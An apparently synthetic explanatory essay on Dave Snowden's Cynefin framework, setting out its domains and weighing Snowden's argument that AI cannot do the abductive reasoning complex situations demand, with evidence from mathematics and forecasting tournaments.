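# Dave Snowden's Cynefin framework and its use for artificial intelligence and automation

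## What is the Cynefin framework, and what does it tell a decision-maker to do?

Cynefin (roughly "kuh-NEV-in") is a decision-making framework that sorts situations by how cause and effect work in them and recommends a sequence of actions for each kind. Dave Snowden, a Welsh management consultant, began developing it in 1999 at IBM, where he worked on knowledge management (tracking what an organisation's people know and getting that knowledge to those who need it). The Welsh word means something like "habitat". Kurtz and Snowden (2003), in *The new dynamics of strategy*, explain it as "the place of our multiple affiliations", meaning the cultural, religious and tribal roots that shape people in ways they are not fully aware of.

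Snowden first used the framework to distinguish formal communities inside a company from informal ones. His company's wiki, in its entry *Cynefin*, credits the management theorist Max Boisot with the early and lasting idea that contexts where effects can in principle be predicted from causes differ in kind from those where they cannot. Snowden left IBM in 2004 and founded what is now The Cynefin Company in 2005. By 2007 the American defence research agency DARPA had applied the framework to counterterrorism, and Singapore's government was using it in a programme for spotting risks early.

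In their 2003 paper, Snowden and his collaborator Cynthia Kurtz begin by criticising management theory. They argue that consultants and policy teams rely on three assumptions. The assumption of order is that human affairs contain stable causal relations that investigation can uncover, so studying past successes yields a "best practice" for the future. The assumption of rational choice is that people choose only to minimise pain or maximise pleasure, so a manager can steer them by changing the rewards. The assumption of intentional capability is that anyone who acquires a capability means to use it. It leads us to treat everything a rival does as deliberate, even though we accept that we do some things by accident ourselves. Kurtz and Snowden accept that these assumptions hold in some contexts but object to applying them everywhere. They are equally critical of business books that treat everything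 as complex.

### The five domains

Cynefin's five domains are based on three kinds of system: ordered, complex and chaotic. In The Cynefin Company's *Cynefin St David's 2021 (1 of 3)* (2021), Snowden compares them to solid, liquid and gas, because moving between them takes or releases energy. They differ in their constraints, meaning anything that limits or shapes what the parts of a system can do. In an ordered system, the constraints are tight enough to make outcomes predictable, though according to the wiki page *Cynefin Domains*, only for as long as those constraints last. Ordered systems are divided into two domains, depending on whether everyone can see the causes or only experts can. The fifth domain is the state of not knowing which of the other four applies.

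| Domain | Earlier names | Sequence of action | Constraints | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Known (2003), simple (2007), later obvious | Sense, categorise, respond | Rigid | Best |
| Complicated | Knowable (2003) | Sense, analyse, respond | Governing | Good |
| Complex | Same name throughout | Probe, sense, respond | Enabling | Exaptive (earlier emergent) |
| Chaotic | Chaos | Act, sense, respond | None effective | Novel |
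| Confused or aporetic | Disorder | Work out which domain applies | None specified | Aporetic |

In the clear domain, any reasonable person can see how cause leads to effect. *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making* (Snowden and Boone, *Harvard Business Review*, 2007) gives the example of a borrower who pays too little on a loan. A clerk notices the shortfall (sense), looks up how the loan documents treat partial payments (categorise), and refuses the money or applies it as the terms require (respond). The constraints are rigid, and Snowden thinks this is the only domain where the phrase "best practice" is legitimate.

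It is also the only place where Snowden and his co-author, the American consultant Mary Boone, mention automation. In such contexts, they write, "decisions can be easily delegated, and functions are automated". Their summary table for leaders lists "Delegate" as part of the leader's job only here. They have in mind delegating to line workers, whose years of experience, they say, often give them deep insight into the job. They are describing how routine work runs, and they do not argue that machines must keep out of the other domains. The broader claim that machines suit ordered situations needs more support than their one sentence about automation.

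Cause and effect are as stable in the complicated domain as in the clear one, but finding them takes analysis or expertise. A driver can hear an engine knocking, for example, but needs a mechanic to say why. More than one answer may be right, so the framework recommends "good" practice rather than "best" practice. Governing constraints, such as laws, rules and codes, define where an expert can be trusted. Kurtz and Snowden hold that everything in this domain could in principle move into the clear one, and that only time and money prevent it. They also think entrained habits of thought are most dangerous here, since a small error in an assumption can lead to a false conclusion that nobody traces back to it. Snowden and Boone add that experts who have invested in a body of knowledge tend to dismiss outsiders' ideas. As a counterexample, they cite a shoe manufacturer that asked everyone in the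 company for designs and got one of its best sellers from a security guard.

The framework departs furthest from ordinary management advice in the complex domain. Patterns there arise from interactions among too many agents to analyze, and they make sense only in hindsight. Kurtz and Snowden call this retrospective coherence: once a pattern has settled, the path to it looks logical, but any other path events might have taken would have looked logical too. A pattern may repeat for a while but won't necessarily continue, and watching the system can disturb it. Snowden and Boone contrast a Ferrari, which a mechanic can take apart and reassemble unchanged, with the Brazilian rainforest.

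So the decision-maker first runs safe-to-fail probes, which are small experiments they can recover and learn from if they fail. Snowden insists on running several in parallel, because more than one explanation is plausible. The decision-maker then reinforces the patterns they like and disrupts the rest. Kurtz and Snowden illustrate this with a group of West Point graduates whose final assignment was to manage playtime at a kindergarten. The graduates used their preparation time to set objectives and draw up backup plans, but the result was chaos. They then observed experienced teachers, who let the children play freely at first and stepped in only to steady the games they wanted and break up the ones they did not.

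Constraints in this domain are enabling. In a crisis guide for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2021), Snowden and the designer Alessandro Rancati explain that an enabling constraint fixes the why, the what or the how of a task, but never all three. Their example is a daily breakfast for a work unit. Colleagues will share knowledge there as a by-product, but if each breakfast has a set theme, the habit soon dies or takes too much effort to maintain. Practice in this domain is exaptive, a term from evolutionary biology, where exaptation means putting an existing trait to a new use. The microwave oven came about this way, after a Raytheon engineer noticed that a radar set had started to melt the chocolate bar in his pocket.

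Some examples don't fit neatly into one domain. Snowden and Boone classify the rescue of Apollo 13 as complex because none of the engineers knew beforehand what would work. But the engineers were experts working with known parts and physics, so a reader could as easily call the problem complicated.

In the chaotic domain, a leader can see no usable link between cause and effect and has no time to look for one. Snowden and Boone give the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. The leader acts first, giving top-down orders to restore some stability, then senses where stability has returned and where it has not, and then works to turn the chaos into something merely complex. By 2021 Snowden was describing the aim more narrowly, as acting decisively to keep the most options open, without trying to settle the issue. The danger is that a leader cannot stop commanding afterwards. Rudy Giuliani,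 New York's mayor at the time, was praised for his directives during the attacks but criticised for using the same manner in the everyday running of the city.

The fifth domain was first called "disorder". Kurtz and Snowden noticed that people who disagree about a situation each treat it as belonging to the domain where they feel strongest: those who like stability want rules, experts want more research, politicians want more contacts, and would-be dictators want control. The remedy in the 2007 article is to break the situation into parts and assign each part to one of the other four domains.

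Snowden later decided that the label "disorder" covered two different states. In The Cynefin Company's *Cynefin St David’s Day 2020 (1 of 5)* (2020), he says the change was prompted by a message from John van Breda of Stellenbosch University, who had watched students trying to move every unresolved issue out of the disorder domain. Van Breda wanted to tell them that some issues could stay there, and was reminded of aporia, the philosopher Jacques Derrida's word for an impasse or puzzlement that one accepts instead of forcing a tidy answer. The domain is now called "confused" when people do not know where they are and have not noticed, and "aporetic" when they deliberately hold the question open, often by posing a paradox that makes them think differently. People can move from the aporetic state into any domain except the clear one.

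### The Palatine shootings

Snowden and Boone open their article with a case that, in their view, involved four domains at the same time. In January 1993, seven people were shot dead at a fast-food restaurant in Palatine, a suburb of Chicago. Walter Gasior, the deputy police chief, was both an administrator and the department's spokesman. He had to get information to the media immediately to stem the initial panic (chaotic), keep the department's routine work going by established procedure (clear), call in experts (complicated), and calm the town over the following days and weeks, when parents were afraid to send their children to school (complex).

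Snowden and Boone draw their lesson from the last task, which was the hardest. Gasior set up a forum where business owners, students, teachers and parents could share their worries and hear the facts. If he had treated the matter as clear, he might have told people to carry on, which would have reassured nobody. If he had treated it as complicated, he might have brought in experts to declare the town safe, and risked his credibility.

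The case illustrates well that Cynefin sorts the separate problems within an event rather than the event as a whole. It is weak evidence for the framework, though, because Gasior acted six years before the framework existed, its creators chose the case and labelled its parts afterwards, and nobody can know how the town would have reacted to a panel of experts.

### The fall from clear to chaotic

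The clear domain sits next to the chaotic one on the Cynefin diagram, and Snowden and Boone warn of three ways to go wrong in clear situations. Leaders who always want condensed information may treat a problem as simple when it is not. Past success may blind people to new ways of thinking. When all goes smoothly, leaders can also grow complacent, miss a change in the context and react too late. Snowden and Boone write that this complacency is the most common cause of a collapse into chaos. They support this with no count, only the example of once-dominant technologies that more dynamic rivals overtook.

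Kurtz and Snowden described the same movement in 2003 as asymmetric collapse. The longer and more complete the stability, the more likely the collapse, because decision-makers do not notice what falls outside the pattern they expect until the system breaks. Frightened people then accept harsh order to restore calm, the new order also becomes rigid, and the organisation swings back and forth between the two domains.

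The same paper also helps explain why the drop is so sudden. Before Snowden began describing the domains in terms of constraints, he and Kurtz distinguished them by the strength of two kinds of connection, those between a centre and the parts it directs and those among the parts themselves. In the clear domain the central connections are strong and the others weak, while in the chaotic domain both are weak. A clear system that loses its central control therefore has only weak connections left to hold it together, whereas a complicated system still has strong connections among its parts. Snowden now draws the boundary between clear and chaotic as a cliff, which he says people walk off when they are too confident in rigid constraints.

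To guard against complacency, leaders should stay in touch with the work without micromanaging it and give dissenters a channel, anonymous if necessary, to warn of it. *Cynefin Domains* adds that work should move into the clear domain only when it is stable enough and the shift carries little risk. The warning channel depends on having people close enough to the routine to notice when it stops fitting, and automating a function outright may leave no one in that position.

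### A sense-making device

Snowden intends Cynefin for sense-making, by which he means working out what is going on well enough to act. He resists treating it as a sorting grid in which a decision-maker finds the right box and follows its instructions. Kurtz and Snowden contrast sense-making with categorisation, where the boxes are set before anyone looks at the facts and one of them, usually the top right, is considered the best. No Cynefin domain is better than another, and in full use a group builds the framework anew from its own material.

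The exercise starts with concrete items, such as events, decisions or anecdotes, that bear on one issue. The group agrees what the four extreme corners mean for that issue, then places every item where it seems to belong, with plenty of argument. The participants draw lines between the clusters only after placing all the items. This leaves a large area of disorder in the middle, which they shrink by discussion. When one group found that the only items in its chaotic corner were accidents it had invented because the facilitators required them, a participant said, "We are being complacent, aren't we?" If two groups put the same item in different domains, Kurtz and Snowden think both can learn from the difference.

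This makes the framework hard to test. Kurtz and Snowden place its value more in its effect on the people who use it than in logical argument or empirical verification, and their evidence for that effect is what they observed with their own clients. They also describe order, complexity and chaos as real states of the world. This is hard to reconcile with letting each group negotiate its own boundaries, because if complexity is a fact about a situation, a group can agree fully and still be wrong.

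In practice, many people use Cynefin as a grid, and Snowden has conceded on The Cynefin Company's blog that for a lot of them this is more than good enough. Stephen Quest, who became head of the Joint Research Centre in 2020, writes in the foreword to the crisis guide that he first heard Snowden speak in 2010 and began asking whether a problem was simple, complicated or complex. He found this helpful but also "very superficial".

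Snowden and Rancati (2021) prepared the guide during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it is the framework's most prominent use by a public body. It takes an organisation through a crisis in four stages: assess, adapt, repurpose (or "exapt") and transcend. The organisation first imposes hard constraints to gain time, as governments did with lockdowns, and then loosens them, because no state can enforce confinement indefinitely without a reaction. The Commission published the guide with a notice that it does not represent Commission policy.

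## Which decisions does Snowden leave to machines, and what does he fear?

The business journalist Thomas Stewart (2002) matched machines to Cynefin's domains five years before Snowden and Boone wrote their one sentence on automation. In *How to Think With Your Gut*, he used Snowden's kinds of problem and wrote that artificial intelligence "copes well" with the complicated kind. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Stewart thought it treated chess as a complicated problem by looking at every possible sequence of moves. He was right that Deep Blue won by calculation, but no computer can look at every sequence. Deep Blue had to stop after a limited number of moves and score the position it had reached.

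Stewart put the board game Go in the complex domain and wrote that AI "can't seem to understand" it. Go masters, he wrote, contemplate a game more than they analyse it, and wait for patterns to surface. He made a similar distinction in insurance. Sue Stafford, a philosopher who had studied underwriters while designing systems for insurers, told him that underwriting software was good only for simple cases. For a case such as a diabetic actuary who skydives and teaches Sunday school, the best human underwriters emptied the file onto a desk to see everything at once.

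In 2016 the program AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Stewart probably put Go in the wrong domain, since its rules stay the same whatever the players do and both players see the whole board, though the result might instead mean that machines can handle complex problems. But anyone who defends the framework by reclassifying Go has to settle a problem's domain before seeing how the machine does. If people move a problem into the complicated domain each time a machine solves it, no result could count against the claim that complex problems need people.

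### Matching methods to domains

The British statistician Simon French made the pairing more precise. He saw little value in Cynefin when he first heard Snowden present it, but changed his mind after using it to study how authorities handle emergencies. His paper *Cynefin, Statistics and Decision Analysis* (French, 2012), published in the *Journal of the Operational Research Society* in 2013, distinguishes four levels of help that an analyst or a computer can give a decision-maker. The table shows the main methods he recommends at each level.

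| Domain | Present the data | Forecast | Work out what each option would lead to | Rank the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Databases | Forecasting models | Simulation | AI, such as expert systems and neural networks |
| Complicated | Databases and management information systems | Statistical inference and forecasting | Simulation and mathematical optimisation | Decision trees and influence diagrams |
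| Complex | Group methods for structuring a problem, exploratory data analysis, data mining | Expert judgement | Scenario planning | Simple decision trees and simple scoring models |
| Chaotic | Trial and error | Trial and error | Trial and error | Trial and error |

In his text, French allows AI in the complicated domain too, but not beyond it, because AI needs large training sets and only situations that repeat can supply them. He thinks data mining can help in a complex situation, but a person has to separate the interesting patterns from the spurious ones, because events there do not repeat often enough for a significance test. He also warns against confusing a complex situation with a very large model. If people understand each cause and effect but struggle to compute the result, the problem is ordered, and more computing power helps.

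Snowden uses the 1986 Chernobyl accident as an example of a problem treated as if it belonged to the wrong domain. At first the authorities faced a problem they could analyse, although they were very unsure how much radiation had escaped and where it had gone. They kept treating the aftermath as a technical problem of radiation protection while the social and cultural harm grew, and the affected communities eventually rejected most of their proposals. Better models of the radiation would not have fixed this. A later project, ETHOS, sent in teams from several disciplines and involved local people in rebuilding their quality of life.

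French does not think the boundaries are hard or permanent. He describes the growth of science as a movement from the chaotic domain through the complex and complicated ones to the clear one, so the area open to formal methods should grow as knowledge does. *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction* (French, 2025), a paper for the Royal Statistical Society's conference of September 2026, uses the framework to discuss which statistical methods suit exploratory studies and which suit confirmatory ones.

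### The company's account of March 2026

French's limit on AI rests on a shortage of data, which a new technique might overcome. Snowden's company, The Cynefin Company, gives a different reason in its newsletter *Where Machines Work Best and Why Humans Remain Indispensable* (2026), which is that machines do not understand what they process. "The Cynefin Co. Team" signed the text, which also advertised a two-day event in Dublin, so it is safer to treat it as the company's view than as Snowden's own wording.

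In this account, someone has to judge which domain a situation belongs to before anyone applies a method. The company argues that machines optimise within known parameters, whereas this judgement means questioning the parameters themselves. It therefore gives the confused or aporetic domain to people.

In clear situations machines "dominate by design", because they are fast, consistent and do not tire. People write the rules, watch for drift and step in when conditions change. In complicated situations machines process large amounts of data, find correlations and help with optimisation, but experts interpret the output and make the decision. In complex situations people lead the probing experiments. Machines can detect patterns afterwards, amplify feedback and support learning, though the company holds that they "cannot create meaning". In chaotic situations a person must act first, and machines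 may help with monitoring later.

To summarise this as "AI fails in complex situations" would overstate it, since the company gives machines supporting work there.

The reasoning is weaker than the layout suggests. The company promises to settle the question without "debating capability", but most of its reasons are claims about capability, namely that machines do not understand context, trade-offs or consequences. It offers no test or study to support them. For the chaotic domain, it also argues that authority, accountability and moral judgement belong to people. That could hold however capable machines become, because a society can require a person to answer for an emergency order even when a machine would have given a better one.

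### An illustration: one hospital

In an imaginary hospital that divides work this way, software calculates each child's dose of a common antibiotic from body weight and blocks any order above the limit. This is a clear situation in Cynefin's terms. Pharmacists write the rule and watch for changes that would make it wrong, such as a supplier delivering the drug at a different strength.

Software marks a shadow on a lung scan. A radiologist compares it with older scans and the patient's history, and decides with colleagues whether to take a biopsy, watch and wait, or do nothing. This is a complicated situation, and the software's mark is one of several things they consider.

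The hospital also wants staff to report near misses, which many keep quiet about. Nobody can predict what will change the habit, so managers try several small experiments at once. One ward shortens the form, another starts each shift with a story about a mistake, and a third lets staff report to someone outside their line of management. Software counts the reports and shows where they rise. Staff and managers then have to work out whether a rise means more honesty or more accidents, and which experiments to extend.

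One night a hospital's network fails and staff can no longer see patient records. The senior nurse orders paper charts, sends runners to the laboratory and diverts ambulances before anyone knows the cause. Monitoring software becomes useful once engineers start restoring systems.

A power cut is a harder case for the company's account. The standby generator starts by itself, faster than any manager could give an order, so a machine acts first. The company could reply that engineers foresaw power cuts and wrote a rule for them, which makes that part of the emergency clear. This is a fair reply, but it means that machines can take over any part of a crisis that someone has foreseen, leaving people only the parts that no one foresaw.

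Suppose finally that medication errors rise. The cause could be a bad dosing rule, a fault that a specialist could trace, or exhausted staff who have stopped checking one another's work. Under the company's scheme, people have to decide which kind of problem it is before they use any of the software.

### SenseMaker

The Cynefin Company itself sells software for complex situations, called SenseMaker. People describe something that happened to them and interpret their own stories, and the software displays the patterns across all the answers. The company states on its home page, *Making Sense of Complexity*, that this reduces researcher bias and reveals what surveys, interviews and dashboards often miss. A nurse in the imaginary hospital might describe a near miss that she never reported, then mark how much the story was about lack of time, habit or fear of a senior colleague. If the stories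 from two wards cluster around fear, the software can show it, but the nurses and their managers still have to decide what to try next.

Snowden explained some of the design in an interview from about 2025, written up by the interviewer in HappySignals' *IT Complexity, Change, and AI*. He said each person should interpret the material without talking to the others, because dominant voices take over once people start talking. Managers can then aim for more stories of one kind and fewer of another. He prefers this to a numerical target, which staff learn to game, as call-centre workers do when they close a ticket and reopen it.

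In his slides for Cognitive Edge (2026), his company's original name, Snowden urges people to "remove all interpretative layers". SenseMaker cannot fully do this, because whoever writes the questions chooses which meanings a teller can record. A nurse whose real reason was loyalty to a friend, for example, may find no place to mark it. The claim that SenseMaker reduces bias also comes from the company that sells it.

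In the HappySignals interview, Snowden says his company can build data sets from past upheavals and use them to alert executives that a change may be coming, though not when. This goes further than the newsletter because it gives machines a task before anyone has run an experiment.

### The warning of 2019

Snowden's fears extend well beyond the use of machines in the wrong domain. In Cognitive Edge's August 2019 blog post *Swarm ‘intelligence’ 2 of 2*, he ranked AI with nuclear war, biological engineering and global warming as an existential threat to humanity. He blamed the pace of change, the public's lack of attention to the consequences, malicious intent and blind optimism.

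The swarm in the title is Snowden's image of AI. He says algorithms respond to stimuli as insects in a swarm do, and the whole "has no intention, no governing ethic or purpose". In the language of complexity theory, he calls this an "unbuffered feedback loop". A buffer is anything that slows or weakens a reaction before it feeds back into the system. Without one, a trading program might sell when a price falls, pushing the price lower and causing other programs to sell too.

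Snowden mentions trading algorithms that led to "the financial melt down" but does not say which meltdown he means. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 fits much better than the crisis of 2008, which grew mainly out of mortgage lending and bank debt. In the flash crash, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated traders reacted to one another. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped to stop the fall, so the buffer need not be a person. Snowden's concern also applies better to many interacting programs than to a single system that answers one user.

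His other fears concern people more than machines. He thinks AI can sort people into "self reinforcing clusters of prejudice" for the convenience of politicians and marketers. He also worries about training data, and says the gender bias of recruitment software is only a small part of the problem. He argues that the question of whether computers will overtake human intelligence is already compromised, because people are "planning to meet them half way". In his view, management by process and spreadsheet and dependence on devices have made people "more AI like", and much of this can happen without AI.

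Snowden presented these points as rhetorical devices, though he stood by them. They do not describe an existential threat in the usual sense. Biased hiring and political manipulation do serious harm, but he does not describe how they could end humanity. He comes closest when he warns against letting algorithms run unchecked in war, and he treats that danger as obvious.

In the same post, Snowden says he is not a Luddite. He calls many uses of digital technology "profoundly valuable and human", from navigation to better medical diagnosis, and thinks denial is the last thing anyone needs. His remedies are mostly educational. He wants ethics to be part of an engineer's core education, not just training added afterwards, and says individual practitioners can read a basic book on ethics or bring in philosophy and anthropology graduates as outside reviewers. In a later post for The Cynefin Company,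 he refuses to use the term "artificial intelligence" but tries the image generator DALL-E, asking it to illustrate people managing complex patterns in nature. He finds the result far more rigidly structured than the photograph he sets beside it.

### The loss of judgement

In the later HappySignals interview, Snowden restates his half-joke about meeting computers half way as a factual claim. He says there is "strong evidence" that people who use AI lose the capacity to exercise judgement, particularly moral judgement. He also warns that a system trained on data trawled from the web will reinforce old prejudices and miss what is new, and he advises organisations to design their own training sets. His underlying reason is that people evolved to reason by abduction, while AI works by induction.

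He cites no study as evidence for the loss of judgement, and the interview is an unreliable source for facts. According to it, he called large language models the biggest contributor to global warming, but all data centres together produce only a small share of the world's emissions. It also says he put the brain's power use at four megawatts, when the real figure is about twenty watts. The interviewer may have garbled some of this.

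Snowden's writing on intuition offers a better argument for the fear. In the post for The Cynefin Company, he quotes the late Larry Prusak, an American writer on knowledge management, who called intuition "compressed experience". London taxi drivers can find their way without conscious thought because they spent two years or more learning the city's streets by scooter. If people acquire judgement this way, the company's division of labour could prevent them from acquiring the judgement it relies on. The radiologist who must lead on a difficult scan learned by reading thousands of ordinary ones, which a hospital would hand to software first. The newsletter calls for human expertise in complicated situations but doesn't explain how people will go on acquiring it.

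In January 2026 the Gurteen Knowledge Letter (2026), a monthly newsletter on knowledge management, recommended two of Snowden's videos about AI. The shorter one, *AI Can Assist Our Thinking But It Shouldn't Replace Our Judgement*, states his position in its title. The other, *An AI Rant*, is a conversation of over two hours with Simon Wardley, a British strategist known for a method of mapping how the parts of a business evolve. The Lounge, which hosted it, promised that the two men would agree on some points about AI and disagree on others. Snowden also helps run a leadership event, Mannaz's *Beyond the algorithm*, whose organisers list "more responsible and effective AI adoption" among its benefits.

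Snowden's view has become firmer since 2019 without changing direction. In the swarm post he asked when machine intelligence can augment human judgement, and "when or if" it should replace that judgement. According to the video title, it should not. The interview and the newsletter don't repeat the comparison with nuclear war, which doesn't mean he has retracted it, and both focus on what people may lose or must keep. The treatment of complicated problems has shifted more. In 2002 Stewart, drawing on Snowden, was content to let AI handle them, but in 2026, after two decades of progress in AI, the company wants people to make every decision about them.

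## Is Snowden right that AI cannot do the reasoning that complex situations need?

Snowden's main reason for keeping people in charge of complex situations is a claim about logic. Snowden (2026), in *RSGT2026 Dave Snowden Keynote*, puts it in one line on a slide: "Abduction is how humans reason; computers are inductive". Induction means inferring a general rule from past instances, while abduction means forming a hypothesis that would explain a surprising observation. He doesn't set out the whole argument in one place, but its steps appear across his talks and his company's writing:

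1. In a complex situation the past is a poor guide. "What worked before may not work again", as The Cynefin Company wrote in its March 2026 newsletter.
2. Acting well there takes abduction.
3. AI can only do induction from its training data.
4. People are good at abduction.
5. So people must lead.

According to the entry *Abduction* in the company's wiki, abductive reasoning becomes more appropriate the less certain we are that past observations will repeat. This is plausible, though acting well may not always require reasoning. Exaptation, Snowden's model for practice in the complex domain, happens in evolution without anyone forming a hypothesis.

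The same argument explains why Snowden avoids the word "intelligence". He regards abduction as a uniquely human ability, so calling a machine intelligent would credit it with something he thinks it lacks. On The Cynefin Company's blog in January 2024, he wrote of "algorithmic insights" instead, and two days later he titled a post *Algorithmic Induction*. He explained his reason in the Amplifying Cognition podcast episode *Dave Snowden on abductive reasoning, estuarine mapping, AI and human capability* (2023), saying he wouldn't worry about AI if it were going to be intelligent, but "it's just a super-fast set of algorithms".

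### Three meanings of abduction

Snowden explains the three kinds of inference with an example from Erik Larson, a philosopher and programmer who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The example goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the term "abduction".

If all the beans in a bag are white and these beans are from the bag, then these beans are white. This is deduction, and its conclusion must be true if the premises are true. If you take a handful of beans from the bag, see that they are white and conclude that all the beans in the bag are white, you are using induction, and the next bean could prove you wrong. If you know that the bag holds only white beans, find some white beans on the table and conclude that they came from the bag, you are using abduction. They could have come from somewhere else, but the idea is worth checking.

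The example makes abduction look easy because the bag is in plain sight. The hard part is thinking of a possible explanation, and Peirce was interested in where new ideas come from. In his account, something surprises us, we notice that a certain explanation would make it unsurprising, and we begin to suspect that the explanation is true.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman wrote in 1965 about "inference to the best explanation", which means comparing several hypotheses and accepting the one that best accounts for the evidence. Computers can do a version of this with Bayes' theorem, by which the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is proportional to P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis). For example, someone picks one of two large bags at random and draws three beans from it. One bag holds only white beans, and the other is half white and half black. The all-white bag yields three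 white beans every time and the mixed bag one time in eight, so if all three beans are white, the probability that they came from the all-white bag is 8/9. This calculation only compares the hypotheses already listed and can't produce a new one, such as a third bag.

Snowden's own definition is the "shortest possible connection" between things that seem unconnected. He links it to metaphor, and to art and music, which he thinks developed in humans because abstraction frees people to make unexpected connections. At the time of the podcast, for example, he was working on what organisations could learn from how animals and indigenous people search for food when they don't know where it is.

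Whether AI can abduce depends on which kind of abduction a critic means. If it means choosing among explanations, programs that calculate the most probable diagnosis from a list of diseases already do it. Showing that AI can do Peirce's kind would take evidence that a machine has produced a good hypothesis nobody gave it. Snowden's kind is the hardest to test, because he offers no way to measure the distance between two ideas. A language model will also connect almost any two things on request, so a test would have to judge whether the connection is useful.

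Snowden cites Larson for the view that machine abduction may be impossible, but the two may not mean the same thing by "abduction". Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences*, a review of Larson's book, equates abduction with inference to the best explanation. It also attributes to Larson the point that people must painstakingly program whatever computers "know". Language models have since learned a great deal from text without anyone entering it fact by fact.

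### Do language models only appear to abduce?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and three co-authors make a more careful case for Snowden's view of AI in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley et al., 2025). They argue that language models have a "stochastic core" and only appear to reason abductively, that is, to infer the best explanation for what is observed. A model estimates which word or part of a word is likely to come next, picks one and repeats. Because it learned from text in which people explain many things, what it generates often has the form of an explanation.

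Floridi and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom Alice finds unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. Asked what happened, a model might suggest that Bob slipped on the coffee or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and then favour the slip. The model has checked nothing, although its answer resembles an investigator's reasoning. They add that a model tends to offer an explanation even where a careful person would ask for more information, which they call "over-abduction".

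Their argument is conceptual. They wrote Bob's dialogue themselves and ran no experiment. It is also hard to see what would change their minds. When a model beats people at a reasoning task, they reply that it may have met similar problems in training. When engineers add a tool that checks the model's answers, they take this as proof that the model could not check them alone.

Yet Floridi and colleagues distinguish weak abduction, which is forming a hypothesis without committing to it, from strong abduction, which is inferring the best one. They accept that a model can suggest hypotheses a person had not considered, and cite a 2023 study in which investigators found some of an AI's ideas about a crime new and worth exploring. Their main objection is that a model cannot verify its ideas. But in the complex domain people cannot verify theirs by thought alone either, and have to run safe-to-fail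 probes. A manager there needs varied, plausible ideas to try, and even on Floridi and colleagues' account a language model can help to provide them.

*Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, makes the bolder claim that training steers a language model towards what people have written most often, and that the usual ways of picking the next word then discard the rare continuations that might lead to new ideas. It concludes that the way these models are built currently puts scientific and strategic breakthroughs out of their reach.

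Snowden's claim has not held up for mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is at least as hard as solving any problem whose answers are easy to check. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

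Proofs consist of deduction, but deduction does not tell a mathematician what to construct. Someone has to think of an object that would make the result follow if it had the right properties. This is very close to what Peirce meant by abduction. If an expert on the problem had never seen the construction, the AI is unlikely to have copied it from its training data. Describing the system as predicting text is therefore compatible with saying that it has new ideas.

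Snowden could answer that mathematics is an ordered subject. Its rules don't change while someone works on a problem, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof, including this one. An AI can therefore try thousands of bad ideas and discard them with little loss. A manager trying to change a hospital's culture has no such checker. Each experiment takes time and alters the situation, and people may disagree about whether it worked.

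This is a good reply. Mathematics fitted the definition of an ordered subject before any machine did well at it, so the reply doesn't change the classification to suit the result, as reclassifying Go would. But accepting it means giving up the claim that computers are merely inductive, which leaves the narrower claim that AI cannot tell good new ideas from bad ones where there is no quick way to check them.

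Some scientists are more hopeful about AI, even for complex systems, and Ding et al (2025) take nearly the opposite position to Snowden. In *Understanding emergence in complex systems using abductive AI*, a comment for *Nature Reviews Physics*, they argue that AI has made abductive reasoning computationally feasible and offers a new way to study emergent phenomena that traditional methods struggle to capture.

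### Forecasting world events

Forecasting comes closer to the complex domain than mathematics does. Wars, elections and business decisions depend on people who react to one another, and nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare AI systems ("bots") with professional human forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events due by May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It then compared the professionals' combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

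The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
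| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest score, released on 1 December. The remaining gap is so small that chance could easily explain it. The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. An AI finished first for the first time in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a separate public contest, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

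The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of accuracy. One AI ranked above their median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often concern new, one-off events. This comparison is less convincing than it looks because the institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and had to estimate how the same people would do on later questions.

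The AI systems' scores may also depend heavily on market prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, notes that the questions came with a recent market price, which reflects the judgement of the people betting. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, nearly all AI systems, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by repeating the price. Without the price, the institute's own test models scored 51.5, hardly better than the 50 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time. The superforecasters saw the price too. Metaculus's tournament is stronger evidence, because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

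The results also cast some doubt on Snowden's argument that the past is a poor guide. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete. He changed his mind partly because the models have started to solve important open problems in mathematics. He still rates their judgement below ours, but he thinks judgement matters less than he once believed, because an AI can look up how often similar things happened before and do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in the matter, but the scores fit his account. If looking up precedents works this well, events over the next few months resemble the past more than Snowden's argument suggests.

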